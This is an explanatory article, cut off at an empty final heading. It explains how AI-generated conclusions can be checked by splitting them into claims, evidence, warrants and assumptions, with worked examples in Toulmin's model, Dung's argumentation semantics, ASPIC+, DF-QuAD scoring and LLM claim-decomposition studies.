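# Checking AI-generated conclusions by breaking them into claims, evidence and assumptions: methods from computational argumentation and their limits

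## What does it mean to break an AI's conclusion into claims, evidence and assumptions?

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that represents the reasons for and against a conclusion separately, records which reasons attack or support others, and uses those relations to compute what to accept. It grew out of philosophy and legal theory. Researchers built its first formal systems in the 1980s to model everyday reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn a previously reasonable conclusion. More recently, they have applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, whose answers often contain arguments even when they seem only to give information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a set of premises and a conclusion they support.

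In an invented example, a clinic asks a language model whether text-message reminders would reduce missed appointments. The model's answer is that they would, by about 30%, because missed appointments fell from 20% to 14% in a trial elsewhere once reminders began, and the clinic's patients are similar to those in the trial.

A claim is a statement that someone can accept or reject. The main claim here is a forecast that reminders will cut missed appointments at this clinic by about 30%. The answer also contains sub-claims, including that the trial took place, that patients missed 20% of appointments before the reminders and 14% after, and that the two groups of patients are similar. A sub-claim that states a single fact is called atomic.

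Evidence is a text, datum or result that someone offers for or against a claim. The trial result is evidence. The remark about similar patients plays the same role in the sentence, but no text, datum or result supports it, and the model may have no information about the clinic's patients.

An assumption is something an argument depends on but does not establish. A fall from 20% to 14% is six percentage points, or 30% of the original figure. If this clinic's patients miss only 10% of appointments, a 30% cut leaves 7%, while a six-point cut leaves 4%. The model's conclusion assumes that the 30% cut will carry over to this clinic, rather than the six-point cut. It also assumes that the reminders caused the fall, that the clinic does not already send them, and that its patients miss appointments because they forget rather than, for example, because the bus timetable doesn't suit them.

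The only sign of uncertainty is the word "about", which covers little more than rounding. Whether chance could plausibly explain the drop depends on the size of the trial. With 200 appointments before the reminders and 200 after, missed appointments fell from 40 to 28, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide roughly one time in nine. With 2,000 appointments in each period, chance would almost never produce the same drop in the missed-appointment rate.

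A warrant justifies the step from evidence to claim, which here is the step from the trial to the clinic. The warrant would be roughly that a reduction measured in one clinic can be expected in another whose patients are similar. The answer does not include this warrant.

### Toulmin's model of argument

The term "warrant" comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument*, first published in 1958. Toulmin thought that the traditional division into premises and conclusion was too coarse for real arguments, and he based a finer one on how arguments work in law courts. Suppose someone makes a claim and a challenger asks what they have to go on. They reply with facts, which Toulmin calls data and later writers often call grounds. The challenger may accept the facts and still ask how they lead to the claim. More facts cannot settle that, since the same question arises about each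 of them. The answer has to be a general rule, an "inference-licence", which Toulmin calls a warrant. He compares the difference between data and warrants to the difference between questions of fact and questions of law, and notes that "data are appealed to explicitly, warrants implicitly".

Toulmin's standard example is that Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the six parts of the finished model, and the clinic's argument fits them as follows.

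| Part | What it contributes | Harry | The clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assertion at issue | Harry is a British subject | Reminders will cut missed appointments here by about 30% |
| Grounds (data) | The facts offered for it | Harry was born in Bermuda | The fall from 20% to 14% elsewhere; the similarity of the patients |
| Warrant | The rule that licenses the step | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject | Unstated: what a trial measured may be expected where patients are similar |
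| Backing | The reason to trust the rule | The nationality statutes | Unstated: for instance, a record of clinics that repeated a trial and got comparable results |
| Qualifier | The strength of the claim | "Presumably" | "About" |
| Rebuttal | The exceptions | His parents were aliens, or he became an American | Unstated: for instance, the clinic already sends reminders |

Assumptions have no row of their own, and where one puts them affects how one checks them. According to Hitchcock and Verheij (2006) in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on Toulmin's model, one of Toulmin's lessons is that unstated assumptions linking premises to a conclusion are better understood as inference licences than as missing premises. Anyone checking an assumption as a licence has to ask whether the rule holds in general and whether this case is an exception to it, rather than whether some fact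 is true.

Some assumptions say only that a possible rebuttal does not apply. Toulmin observed that Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption that he is British, while his parents not being aliens only rules out one way of defeating that presumption. Similarly, the lack of an existing reminder service is no reason for the clinic to expect a 30% fall, but if the clinic already has one, most of the case for the forecast disappears.

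The warrant in the clinic's case is an argument by analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual weakness of such arguments is that the two cases may not be similar in a way that bears on the feature at issue. Patients may match in age and income but differ in why they stay away, so calling them "similar" gives little support until someone specifies how they are similar.

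### Attacking the evidence, the claim or the step between them

In computational argumentation, an argument attacks another when it counts against it and supports another when it counts in its favour. An objector to the clinic's forecast could attack the evidence by showing that the model misreported the trial. The other two kinds of attack do not dispute the evidence. Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, credit the American philosopher John Pollock with distinguishing them in 1970. A rebutting attack gives a reason for a conflicting conclusion. An undercutting attack, or undercutter, challenges the inference without supporting a different conclusion. Pollock's favourite example was an object that looks red. Its appearance is a reason to believe that it is red, but discovering that a red lamp is shining on it removes that reason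 without suggesting that the object is any other colour.

In the clinic example, a second trial that found no change among similar patients would be a rebutting attack. An undercutter would be evidence that the clinic in the original trial began charging a fee for missed appointments in the same month it began sending reminders. The fall from 20% to 14% would still be real, and reminders might still work, but we could no longer conclude from the fall that they do, because the fee may have caused it. A check that only compares the figures with the trial report would miss this problem.

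Toulmin's "rebuttal" is broader than Pollock's "rebutting". Toulmin used the term both for circumstances that set aside the authority of the warrant, which is close to Pollock's "undercutting", and for circumstances that defeat the conclusion.

Argumentation theorists also look for such weak points systematically. They have catalogued common patterns of argument, called argumentation schemes, and attached a set of critical questions to each. *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) describes these questions as tools for exposing the assumptions behind an argument's premises and for attacking its inference. For an argument from cause to effect, the questions include how strong the general link is and whether other factors are interfering in the particular case. Asking the second question about the clinic's forecast leads a reader to consider the fee. The reader can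 ask it without outside knowledge but needs such knowledge to answer it.

### Why a fluent paragraph is hard to check

The model's answer doesn't separate these parts for the clinic's manager. The only sign of the warrant is the word "because", and the answer states the figures and the guess about similar patients with equal confidence. A manager who looks up the trial and finds both percentages correct will probably trust the forecast more, even though that check doesn't test the step from the percentages to the forecast.

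The difficulty grows with the amount of text. In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) consider a lawyer who asks a chatbot to reconcile statutes, earlier rulings and expert reports, and then has to track by hand how each new piece of evidence changes the case. They argue that as long as the links between evidence and claims stay in the prose, the lawyer and the model must both keep reconstructing the argument, and errors of judgement can spread. Their system stores the argument as an editable Toulmin diagram, partly because this makes disagreement more specific. In their example of a city considering protected bike lanes, an opponent can accept the injury figures but question the rule that makes them relevant, or accept the proposal only for busy streets.

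A longer explanation from the model does not necessarily help. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) lists several shortcuts that a verdict or free-text rationale alone does not reveal. For example, a passage may share names and keywords with the claim but concern a different date or quantity, or several documents may each support part of the claim without describing the same event.

### Two methods

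The decompose-then-verify method splits a text into sub-claims, checks each against evidence and combines the results. The component that judges whether the evidence supports a sub-claim is called the verifier. In the clinic example, it would compare the two percentages with the trial report, and the statement about similar patients with whatever records the clinic holds. A current verifier, the judge in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026), returns one of four verdicts (supported, refuted, not enough information, or conflicting evidence). It also returns the passages it relied on, a stance and a confidence for each passage, and the share of the claim's assertions that the evidence covers. If the judge does not report that the evidence covers the claim's assertions, the system replaces "supported" with "not enough information". By design, it abstains when it cannot show the passage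 behind a verdict.

The other method builds a graph of arguments for and against the main claim and computes a verdict from it. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) prompt a language model to write the arguments and give each a base score between 0 and 1, its strength before any other argument counts. A fixed formula then combines the scores, and the method labels the claim true if its final strength exceeds 0.5. In their example, about whether Spain once banned Kepler's works, the supporting argument has a base score of 0.85 and the attacking argument 0.70. The claim's final strength is 0.75, so the verdict is "true". *MArgE* (2025) extends the approach to several language models that determine the verdict together.

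The two methods suit different claims. Freedman and colleagues give the example of the claim that it is a good idea to drink milk when you have a cough. This doesn't divide naturally into parts, but there are considerations on either side. Milk is a traditional remedy, but no scientific studies confirm that it works. The clinic's forecast needs both methods. A verifier can confirm the trial's figures against a document, but no document records next year's attendance, so the forecast itself has to rest on weighing reasons for and against it.

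### Four senses of "more reliable"

Researchers who report that a method makes conclusions more reliable may mean any of four things, and improving one does not necessarily improve the others.

The simplest improvement is that the verdict is correct more often. On a benchmark, this is the share of verdicts that match the answers its makers recorded. For the clinic, the forecast can be checked only against attendance figures after a year of reminders, and even those could mislead. If missed appointments fall by 30% because the clinic also opens in the evenings, the forecast will have the right number despite a bad argument.

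A stricter demand is that the cited evidence justify the verdict. Dey and Collomosse call the difference between a correct verdict and a justified one the "warrant gap". (Their "warrant" is the cited text itself, whereas Toulmin's is the rule that connects the text to the claim.) They accept a verdict of "supported" only if passages quoted word for word from the evidence entail the full claim, meaning the claim must be true if the passages are. That standard suits reports of fact but is too strict for clinical conclusions, because no report of a trial in one place entails what will happen in another. Evidence can at most create a presumption there that survives the known objections.

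An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. Freedman and colleagues point out that a language model's written reasoning is not guaranteed to be faithful, because the steps need not follow from one another and the answer need not follow from the steps. In their own system, the formula computes the verdict from the graph, so the graph is a faithful explanation of the verdict. The graph does not explain why the model gave one argument 0.85 and another 0.70, and it can be faithful even if those numbers are poor.

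The last sense is whether people catch more errors when the parts are laid out. A system can help by being contestable, which means that a person can dispute a specific part of the reasoning and change the verdict in a predictable way. The clinic's manager could lower the score of the argument about similar patients and see the forecast weaken. But the manager first has to notice that this argument is doubtful. Only experiments that count the errors people find can establish whether a diagram makes that more likely. Vink and colleagues evaluated their system with four professionals, too few to tell whether experts catch more mistakes with such a structure, though enough to learn how they work with it.

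## How does an argumentation framework decide which claims stand?

The clinic's forecast depends on weighing reasons for and against it, and an argumentation framework turns that weighing into a calculation. A framework is a set of arguments and the relations between them, and a semantics is the rule that computes a verdict from it. In the original and simplest version, which Dung (1995) defined in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, the only relation is attack. Dung ignored the content and internal structure of arguments, so the verdict depends only on which arguments attack which.

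Dung wanted to formalise an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best." In his example, two people from warring countries argue about who is blocking negotiations. One says his government can't negotiate because the other's doesn't recognise it. The other replies that the lack of recognition is mutual, so neither has the advantage. The first then says that the other's government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it. If the exchange ends there, the first speaker wins, whether or not the accusation is true, because nobody has answered his objection to his opponent's only counterargument.

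### Computing the grounded set

Suppose the debate about the clinic's forecast contains three arguments:

- **A:** The trial shows that reminders work, so they will work at this clinic.
- **B:** The trial excluded patients without phones, so its result does not carry over to this clinic.
- **C:** Nearly all of this clinic's patients have phones.

Argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. Dung's semantics use a few definitions to specify which sets of arguments someone could reasonably accept together.

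A set is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks itself or another member. The set {A, C} is conflict-free, but {A, B} is not, because B attacks A. A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument, so {C} defends A by attacking B. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. {A, C} is admissible, but {A} is not, because nothing in it attacks B. The empty set is always admissible because it has no members.

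The grounded set is the most cautious of Dung's answers. To find it, start with the empty set, collect every argument that the current set defends, and repeat until nothing changes. Dung writes F(S) for the set of all arguments that S defends, and the grounded set is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. For the clinic, the steps are:

1. F(∅) = {C}. The empty set attacks nothing, so it can defend only arguments that have no attackers, and C is the only one.
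2. F({C}) = {A, C}. B is A's only attacker, and C attacks B.
3. F({A, C}) = {A, C}. B remains outside because nothing attacks C, so the procedure stops.

The grounded set is {A, C}, so the argument for reminders stands. Dung proved that if an admissible set defends an argument, adding that argument produces another admissible set. An argument added at a later step therefore cannot conflict with one added earlier.

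If C is missing, perhaps because nobody has checked how many patients have phones, then B has no attackers and F(∅) = {B}. The set {B} does not defend A, so F({B}) = {B} and the procedure stops. A is not accepted, although A itself is unchanged and nobody has disputed the trial.

In the third case, C is back, and it relies on registration forms on which nearly all patients gave a phone number. A new argument, D, cites a waiting-room survey in which a third of patients said they had no phone. C and D contradict each other, so each attacks the other. All four arguments now have at least one attacker, so the empty set defends none of them. Therefore F(∅) = ∅, and the grounded set is empty.

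An argument is accepted if the grounded set contains it, rejected if the grounded set attacks it, and undecided otherwise. In the second case, A is rejected because the grounded set contains B. In the third case, A, B, C and D are all undecided. The disagreement about phones leaves the forecast undecided, even though neither C nor D mentions reminders.

### When there is more than one defensible position

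The grounded set gives the clinic's manager no conclusion in the third case, but she could take either of two coherent positions. She can accept A and C if she trusts the forms, or B and D if she trusts the survey. Both sets are admissible, and adding another argument to either would create a conflict. Dung calls an admissible set a preferred extension if no larger admissible set contains it.

| Attacks in the framework | Grounded set | Preferred extensions | Status of A in the grounded semantics |
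|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks A; C attacks B | {A, C} | {A, C} | Accepted |
| B attacks A | {B} | {B} | Rejected |
| B attacks A; C attacks B; C and D attack each other | Empty | {A, C} and {B, D} | Undecided |

When there are several preferred extensions, someone must still choose a rule for accepting arguments. A sceptical reasoner accepts an argument only if every preferred extension contains it, while a credulous reasoner accepts it if at least one does. In the third case, the credulous reasoner accepts A but the sceptical reasoner does not. The credulous reasoner would also accept B, even though B attacks A, because each argument is judged separately. Accepting A credulously therefore means only that A belongs to some defensible position.

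Baroni, Toni and Verheij (2020), in a retrospective on Dung's paper, give a medical example with more alternatives. Guidelines favour one drug and a recent clinical trial favours another. Some experts say that the trial had too little evidence, and others say that it had enough. The two recommendations attack each other, as do the two expert opinions, and the opinion that the trial had too little evidence also attacks the recommendation based on the trial. This produces three preferred extensions, because the guideline recommendation can be combined with either expert opinion, but the trial-based recommendation can be combined only with the opinion that the evidence was enough. The grounded set is empty.

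The grounded set can also be more cautious than sceptical acceptance. *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation* (Toni, 2014) gives an abstract example, which can be applied to the clinic. Suppose the clinic is in England, and someone objects to A because the trial may have taken place abroad, under a different health system. One report places the trial in Leeds and another places it in Bristol. The reports attack each other, and each attacks the objection. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded set is empty. But there are two preferred extensions, one for each city, and both contain A. A sceptical reasoner can accept A because the objection fails whichever report is right. The grounded procedure leaves A out because it doesn't treat the two possibilities as separate cases.

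Dung's stable semantics is stricter because it leaves no argument undecided. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Every stable extension is also a preferred extension, and in the three clinic cases the stable and preferred extensions are the same. But some frameworks have no stable extension. Dung's example is a single argument that attacks itself, as when someone relies on a witness's testimony that nothing he says can be trusted. No conflict-free set can contain that argument, and the empty set does not attack it.

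If a program that builds graphs automatically adds one self-attacking argument to the clinic's framework, and no other argument attacks it, the framework no longer has any stable extensions, even if the new argument has nothing to do with reminders. It still has a grounded set and at least one preferred extension. Dung proved that every framework has a preferred extension, and every framework also has exactly one grounded set, though it may be empty.

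### Putting premises and assumptions back inside arguments

Dung's theory provides no way to decide what should attack what. C attacks B in the clinic's framework because someone drew an arrow between them, but both statements could be true. The trial could have excluded patients without phones even if every patient at this clinic has one. To see why C counts against B, we need to know what B assumes.

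Assumption-based argumentation derives the arrows from the contents of the arguments. The person building the model writes a set of rules, marks certain statements as assumptions and gives each assumption one contrary. An argument is a derivation of a claim from assumptions by means of the rules. It attacks another argument when its claim is the contrary of an assumption that the other argument uses. The clinic's debate needs two rules:

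- Reminders will work here if they worked in the trial and the trial fits this clinic.
- The trial does not fit this clinic if it excluded patients without phones and many patients here have no phone.

Two statements are entered as facts: reminders worked in the trial, and the trial excluded patients without phones. A assumes that the trial fits this clinic. B attacks A by deriving the contrary of that assumption, "the trial does not fit this clinic". B assumes that many patients here have no phone, although this was unstated in its original wording. C attacks B by claiming the contrary, "nearly all patients here have phones".

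A contrary is the statement the modeller chooses as grounds for giving up an assumption. Toni calls it a "handle" for opening a debate about the assumption. It need not be the assumption's negation. In her example about whether birds fly, the rule is that a bird flies if it is normal, and the contrary of "Tweety is normal" is "Tweety does not fly". Once the model includes the information that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, the assumption that Tweety is normal is defeated. The relation can also be one-way, because a contrary does not have to be an assumption that someone can attack.

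In this approach, an argument can be attacked only through its assumptions, so an argument without assumptions cannot be attacked. If the manager enters "nearly all patients here have phones" as a fact, the waiting-room survey cannot affect it. To let D attack C, she has to make C depend on an assumption, for example that the registration forms are up to date. What she marks as an assumption therefore determines which parts of the case anyone can dispute.

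*The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2014) describes a different approach, in which the reasoning steps themselves can also be open to attack. ASPIC+ has strict rules, whose conclusions must be true if their premises are, and defeasible rules, whose premises only create a presumption that the conclusion is true. Its premises are either axioms, which cannot be disputed, or ordinary premises, which can. These distinctions allow for three targets of attack, which the paper illustrates with a story about a man called John.

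Suppose we believe that John was in Holland Park this morning and conclude that he was in London, since the park is in London. Jan then tells us that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. If our belief about the park is simply a premise, Jan's testimony attacks that premise, which ASPIC+ calls undermining. If we instead inferred that John was in the park from having seen him there, Jan's testimony attacks the conclusion of a defeasible step, which is a rebutting attack. Finally, we learn that John is a suspect in a robbery in the park that morning and that Jan is his friend. Jan has a reason to lie, so we can no longer infer from his testimony that John was in Amsterdam. This is an undercutting attack on the inference.

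The step from the park to London is strict, so it cannot be attacked. Anyone who thinks John was elsewhere has to attack an earlier part of the argument. Such an attack also counts against everything built on that part, so doubting that John was in the park also casts doubt on the conclusion that he was in London.

In the clinic example, B undercuts A because it leaves the trial's result intact but attacks the inference that the result carries over. Assumption-based argumentation can also represent an undercut, by adding an assumption to the rule. In Toni's murder example, a rule leads from DNA at the scene to the suspect's guilt on the assumption that the DNA evidence is reliable. A known racist collected the sample, which in her model establishes that the evidence is unreliable. The argument for guilt therefore fails, and the presumption of innocence stands again.

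Diagrams in which each node is a single statement need a similar device. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone concludes from a wet lawn that it rained, and the undercutter is that a sprinkler ran overnight. The system inserts an empty node in the link between "the lawn is wet" and "it rained", and the sprinkler statement attacks that node.

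### Letting some attacks fail

ASPIC+ also uses preferences between arguments. A rebutting or undermining attack fails if the argument under attack is strictly preferred to the attacker at the point where they conflict. Modgil and Prakken call a successful attack a defeat. The arguments and defeats form a Dung framework, so all the semantics above apply.

This can resolve the clinic's disagreement about phones. If the manager considers the registration forms more reliable than the survey, C defeats D, D no longer defeats C, and the grounded set becomes {A, C}. If she trusts the survey more, the grounded set becomes {B, D}, and she should reject A, the argument for reminders. Undercutting attacks succeed regardless of preferences, so even if the trial had enrolled 100,000 patients, A would stand only if another argument defeated B.

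Preferences between whole arguments usually have to be derived from preferences between their parts, and Modgil and Prakken compare two ways to do this, using a library example. One argument is that someone is snoring, so he is misbehaving, so the library may refuse him access. The other is that he is a professor, so the library may not refuse him. Suppose the rule against misbehaviour is the strongest, followed by the rule protecting professors and then the rule that snoring is misbehaviour. Suppose also that it is less certain that he snores than that he is a professor. The last-link principle compares only the final rule in each argument, so the library may refuse him. Under the weakest-link principle, which considers every uncertain part, he keeps his access because the argument for refusal has the less certain premise and the weakest rule.

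They then give an argument of the same form about whisky. A person was born in Scotland, so she is Scottish, so she likes whisky. But she loves fitness, so she doesn't like whisky. Here it seems more reasonable to let doubt about the early steps weaken the conclusion, as the weakest-link principle does. Some writers therefore favour the last-link principle for legal rules and the weakest-link principle for questions of fact. The clinic's forecast is a question of fact, so a doubtful early step should weaken it even if the final step is good.

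The extra detail makes more work for a program that has to find the arguments in ordinary text. Cakar and Kristensson (2026), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, convert risk assessments written by language models into graphs. They chose a version of assumption-based argumentation that includes support relations, partly because ASPIC+ would have required their classifier to sort relations into more types. Their system adds known facts as nodes that can attack statements in the assessment but that no statement can attack.

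### Giving arguments numbers

In all of these systems, an argument is accepted, rejected or undecided. The systems can record that B attacks A, but not that B is only a minor objection. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) adds numerical strengths. It consists of arguments, the attacks and supports between them, and a function that assigns each argument a base score between 0 and 1. An argument cannot both attack and support the same other argument. A gradual semantics then computes each argument's strength, also between 0 and 1.

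Freedman and colleagues use a gradual semantics called DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". The calculation begins with arguments that have no attackers or supporters, whose strength equals their base score, and works towards the main claim. For each argument, it first combines the strengths of all the attackers into one number, *a*:

a = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ)

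Here a₁ to aₙ are the strengths of the individual attackers. The same formula combines the supporters' strengths into a number *s*. If there are no attackers, *a* is 0, and if there are no supporters, *s* is 0. The argument's strength then depends on its base score *b* and on which side is stronger:

- If s is greater than a, strength = b + (1 − b) × (s − a).
- If a is greater than s, strength = b − b × (a − s).
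- If they are equal, strength = b.

When the supporters' strength s is greater than the attackers' strength a, the argument's strength moves towards 1 by a fraction s − a of the remaining distance. When the attackers are stronger, it moves towards 0 by a fraction a − s of the remaining distance.

In Freedman and colleagues' example about the ban on Kepler's works, the claim has one supporter at 0.85 and one attacker at 0.70. Each side has only one argument, so no strengths need combining, and s − a = 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15. If the claim has a base score of 0.5, its strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. To reach the 0.75 in their example, it would need a base score of about 0.71, since 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.15 ≈ 0.75.

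The base score therefore matters a good deal when the two sides are close. With the same two arguments, a claim that starts at 0.40 ends at 0.49, below the threshold of 0.5. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) gives every proposal under debate a base score of 0.5, so the balance of arguments alone determines whether it ends above or below 0.5.

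The number of arguments on each side matters too. Suppose the claim starts at 0.5 and gains a second attacker, also with a strength of 0.70. The combined attack is 1 − 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.91, which exceeds the support of 0.85 by 0.06. The claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.47, and the verdict changes to "false". That may be right if the second attacker raises a new objection. But the formula gives the same result if the second attacker only rewords the first, so anyone building the graph has to merge duplicates beforehand.

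The clinic's chain shows how strength passes through several levels. Suppose A has a base score of 0.6, B 0.8 and C 0.9. C has no attackers, so it keeps its 0.9. C's attack reduces B to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08. A, attacked only by B, ends at 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.552. Without C, B would keep its 0.8 and A would fall to 0.12. A threshold of 0.5 therefore gives the same verdicts as the grounded semantics, which accepted A with C present and rejected it without C.

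Dung's framework and DF-QuAD do not always give the same verdict. If A started at 0.52, it would end at about 0.48 in DF-QuAD even with C present, and the verdict would be "false". C removes B's attack altogether in Dung's framework, but B keeps a little of its strength in DF-QuAD. C can therefore restore A almost to its base score in DF-QuAD, but only a supporter can raise A above that score.

Mutual attacks are harder to handle because each argument's strength depends on the other's, so the calculation has no obvious starting point. Freedman and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only trees, in which every argument has exactly one path to the main claim. Cunningham and colleagues allow loops in graphs built from summaries, and repeat the calculation until the strengths roughly stop changing.

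If we do the same for C and D with base scores of 0.8 each, both settle at about 0.44. B also starts at 0.8 and falls to about 0.44, and A falls from 0.6 to 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, A therefore counts as "false", whereas the grounded semantics left it undecided. A program that reports only "true" or "false" would hide that the verdict depends on an unresolved disagreement about phones.

### What the calculation guarantees and what it takes as given

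The graph, the semantics and any scores together determine the verdict. DF-QuAD, for example, will always return 0.575 for the claim with a base score of 0.5 and the two arguments above, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently each time. But if a language model writes the arguments and assigns the scores, running it again may produce a different graph and therefore a different verdict.

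The guarantee also doesn't make the verdict correct. Dung accepted that nobody could formally prove his theory to be the right account of argument. He supported it by showing that it reproduced several established systems of reasoning from incomplete information and solutions to problems in game theory. These results are a good reason to think the definitions handle conflicts between arguments sensibly, but they don't show whether the arguments someone enters are any good.

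A single missing argument can make the result wrong. Suppose nobody tells the clinic's manager about the fee that the other clinic introduced along with its reminders. The grounded set is then {A, C}, so A is accepted. Adding the fee as an argument E that attacks A changes the grounded set to {C, E}. C still attacks B, but nothing attacks E, so the grounded semantics now rejects A. Dung's framework accepts any argument that has no attackers, regardless of its content, so an argument can be accepted only because nobody thought of an objection to it.

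The included arguments may also be wrong. If most of the phone numbers on the clinic's registration forms are for landlines that can't receive texts, C should not defend the forecast. Pirozelli and colleagues point out that judging whether a premise is plausible or an inference is strong often takes common sense and knowledge of the context, which the formal rules do not supply.

Deciding which arguments attack or support others can be difficult. Cunningham and colleagues had three people with expertise in EU politics classify 481 pairs of arguments from European Parliament debates as attack, support or neither. Two people classified each pair, and the third settled any disagreement. Overall agreement was 76.6%. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.30 to 0.54. Two careful people could therefore draw different graphs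 of the same debate and get different verdicts, even though each verdict is reproducible from its graph.

The scores involve similar choices. Cunningham and colleagues gave every argument from a speech a base score of 0.2 because that produced reasonable results in early trials, though they report that other values made little difference to their interpretations. Freedman and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.5 because it suited the task, and did not tune it. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would reverse the verdict on a claim with a final score of 0.575, but not on one with a final score of 0.9.

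## How accurately can language models extract arguments and unstated assumptions?

In most current systems, a language model works from ordinary prose to build the argumentation framework that a semantics then evaluates, or to list the sub-claims that a verifier then checks. If the model leaves out the remark about similar patients in the clinic's answer, no later step will examine it.

To extract an argument, a model has to find the statements worth checking, split them into sub-claims and give each one enough context to make sense alone. To build a graph of the argument, it must also label the premises and the conclusion, link them, and supply the assumptions the author left out. Recent models seem to make few serious errors when they split short factual passages. They score much lower on linking statements, partly because of the scoring methods researchers use. Nobody has a complete list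 of correct unstated assumptions to score models against.

### Finding the statements worth checking

Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) annotated 94 ChatGPT answers for *Factcheck-Bench* and found factual statements in 277 of the 311 sentences. The rest were mostly opinions, questions and remarks about being a language model. When ChatGPT classified the same sentences, it agreed with the annotators on 81% of them. A program that labelled every sentence factual would have agreed on 89%. ChatGPT did worse mainly because it labelled 46 factual sentences as containing no factual statement, so a fact-checking system would have skipped them.

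That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but any system that filters sentences before checking them runs the same risk. Skipping a factual claim can leave an error in place, which is worse than wasting a little effort on checking an opinion. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) therefore does not filter. It checks answers to veterinary questions, and these answers rarely contain unverifiable statements. It keeps every claim and gives more weight to those that could harm an animal if wrong.

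### Splitting a sentence without losing its context

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, illustrate good and bad splits with the invented sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." If a reference work confirms only that Babbage was a mathematician and a philosopher, the share of sub-claims it supports depends on the split.

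| Split | Sub-claims | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Babbage was a mathematician | 1 of 1 |
| Too coarse | Babbage was a French mathematician; Babbage was a philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 |
| Complete and atomic | Babbage was a mathematician; Babbage was a philosopher; Babbage was a food critic; Babbage was French | 2 of 4 |

A split can also add a claim that is not in the sentence, such as that Babbage was a dancer. The writer would then be blamed for an error that the splitting step introduced.

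Wanner and colleagues used six methods to split the same machine-written biographies into sub-claims, then counted the sub-claims that the original sentences supported. The average per biography ranged from 20.0 to 42.3, depending on the method. The biographies' scores for factual accuracy also varied with the method.

The worked examples in the prompt seemed to matter more than the instruction. Two prompts with different instructions but the same examples produced about 32 supported sub-claims each and split one test sentence identically. The method that reached 42.3 supported sub-claims used examples the researchers had split by hand, following the philosopher Bertrand Russell's idea that an atomic fact is either a property of one thing or a relation between things.

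A higher count isn't always better, because the measure rises whenever a method splits a sentence further, even if the extra pieces don't help anyone find an error. Wanner and colleagues had no reference splits to compare with, so they could not determine the ideal number.

People and models also divide sentences differently. Wang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's splits of 277 factual sentences with their annotators' splits and found a different number of sub-claims in 66, about a quarter. ChatGPT produced more sub-claims in 48 of these and fewer in 18. In the other 211 sentences, the wording was close. The true disagreement may be larger, because the annotation tool showed people automatic splits that they could edit, and they might have divided more sentences differently without them.

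Part of the difficulty is that a sub-claim needs context, and adding context makes it less atomic. The clinic's answer stated that missed appointments fell from 20% to 14% in a trial elsewhere once reminders began. A bad split would be:

- Missed appointments fell.
- Patients missed 20% of appointments.
- Patients missed 14% of appointments.

The last two contradict each other when read alone, and the records of many clinics would support the first. A better split would be:

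- In the reminder trial, patients missed 20% of appointments before reminders began.
- In the reminder trial, patients missed 14% of appointments after reminders began.

A verifier can check both sub-claims against the trial report, but both now also include the claim that the trial tested reminders. If it tested phone calls from a nurse instead, both sub-claims are false even though their percentages are right. Wanner and colleagues saw this problem in splits that repeated earlier information in each new sub-claim, which made the error harder to locate.

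Restoring context can also require some reasoning. One answer in *Factcheck-Bench* described Elizabeth II as queen of "15 other Commonwealth realms" besides Canada. To make this claim stand alone, Wang and colleagues suggest giving the total as 16, including Canada. A model that got the addition wrong would introduce a false claim that wasn't in the answer.

Some context doesn't belong to any single sub-claim, so splitting a sentence can lose it. Another sentence in the same answer stated that Canada is a constitutional monarchy "and as such" has no king. The annotators' guidelines would split this into two claims, both of which were true during Elizabeth II's reign. But the split would remove the words "as such" and the inference they express, which wrongly assumes that a constitutional monarchy can't have a king.

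Kartáč and colleagues deal with missing context by giving the splitting model all the preceding text back to the last heading. They inspected 120 randomly chosen segments, most about a sentence long, and found problems in 11. In five the meaning had shifted slightly, in three the split was incomplete, in two a word such as "it" still referred to something outside the sub-claim, and one contained uninformative claims.

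Most of these problems were minor. When the researchers corrected the 11 splits by hand and ran the checks again, the affected segments' scores changed by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found no invented or omitted claims in the 120 segments, though a sample of that size is consistent with such errors in up to about 2.5% of segments. The researchers were also judging their own system, in one specialised field. The next section covers how splitting affects the accuracy of verdicts.

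### Turning a text into a graph

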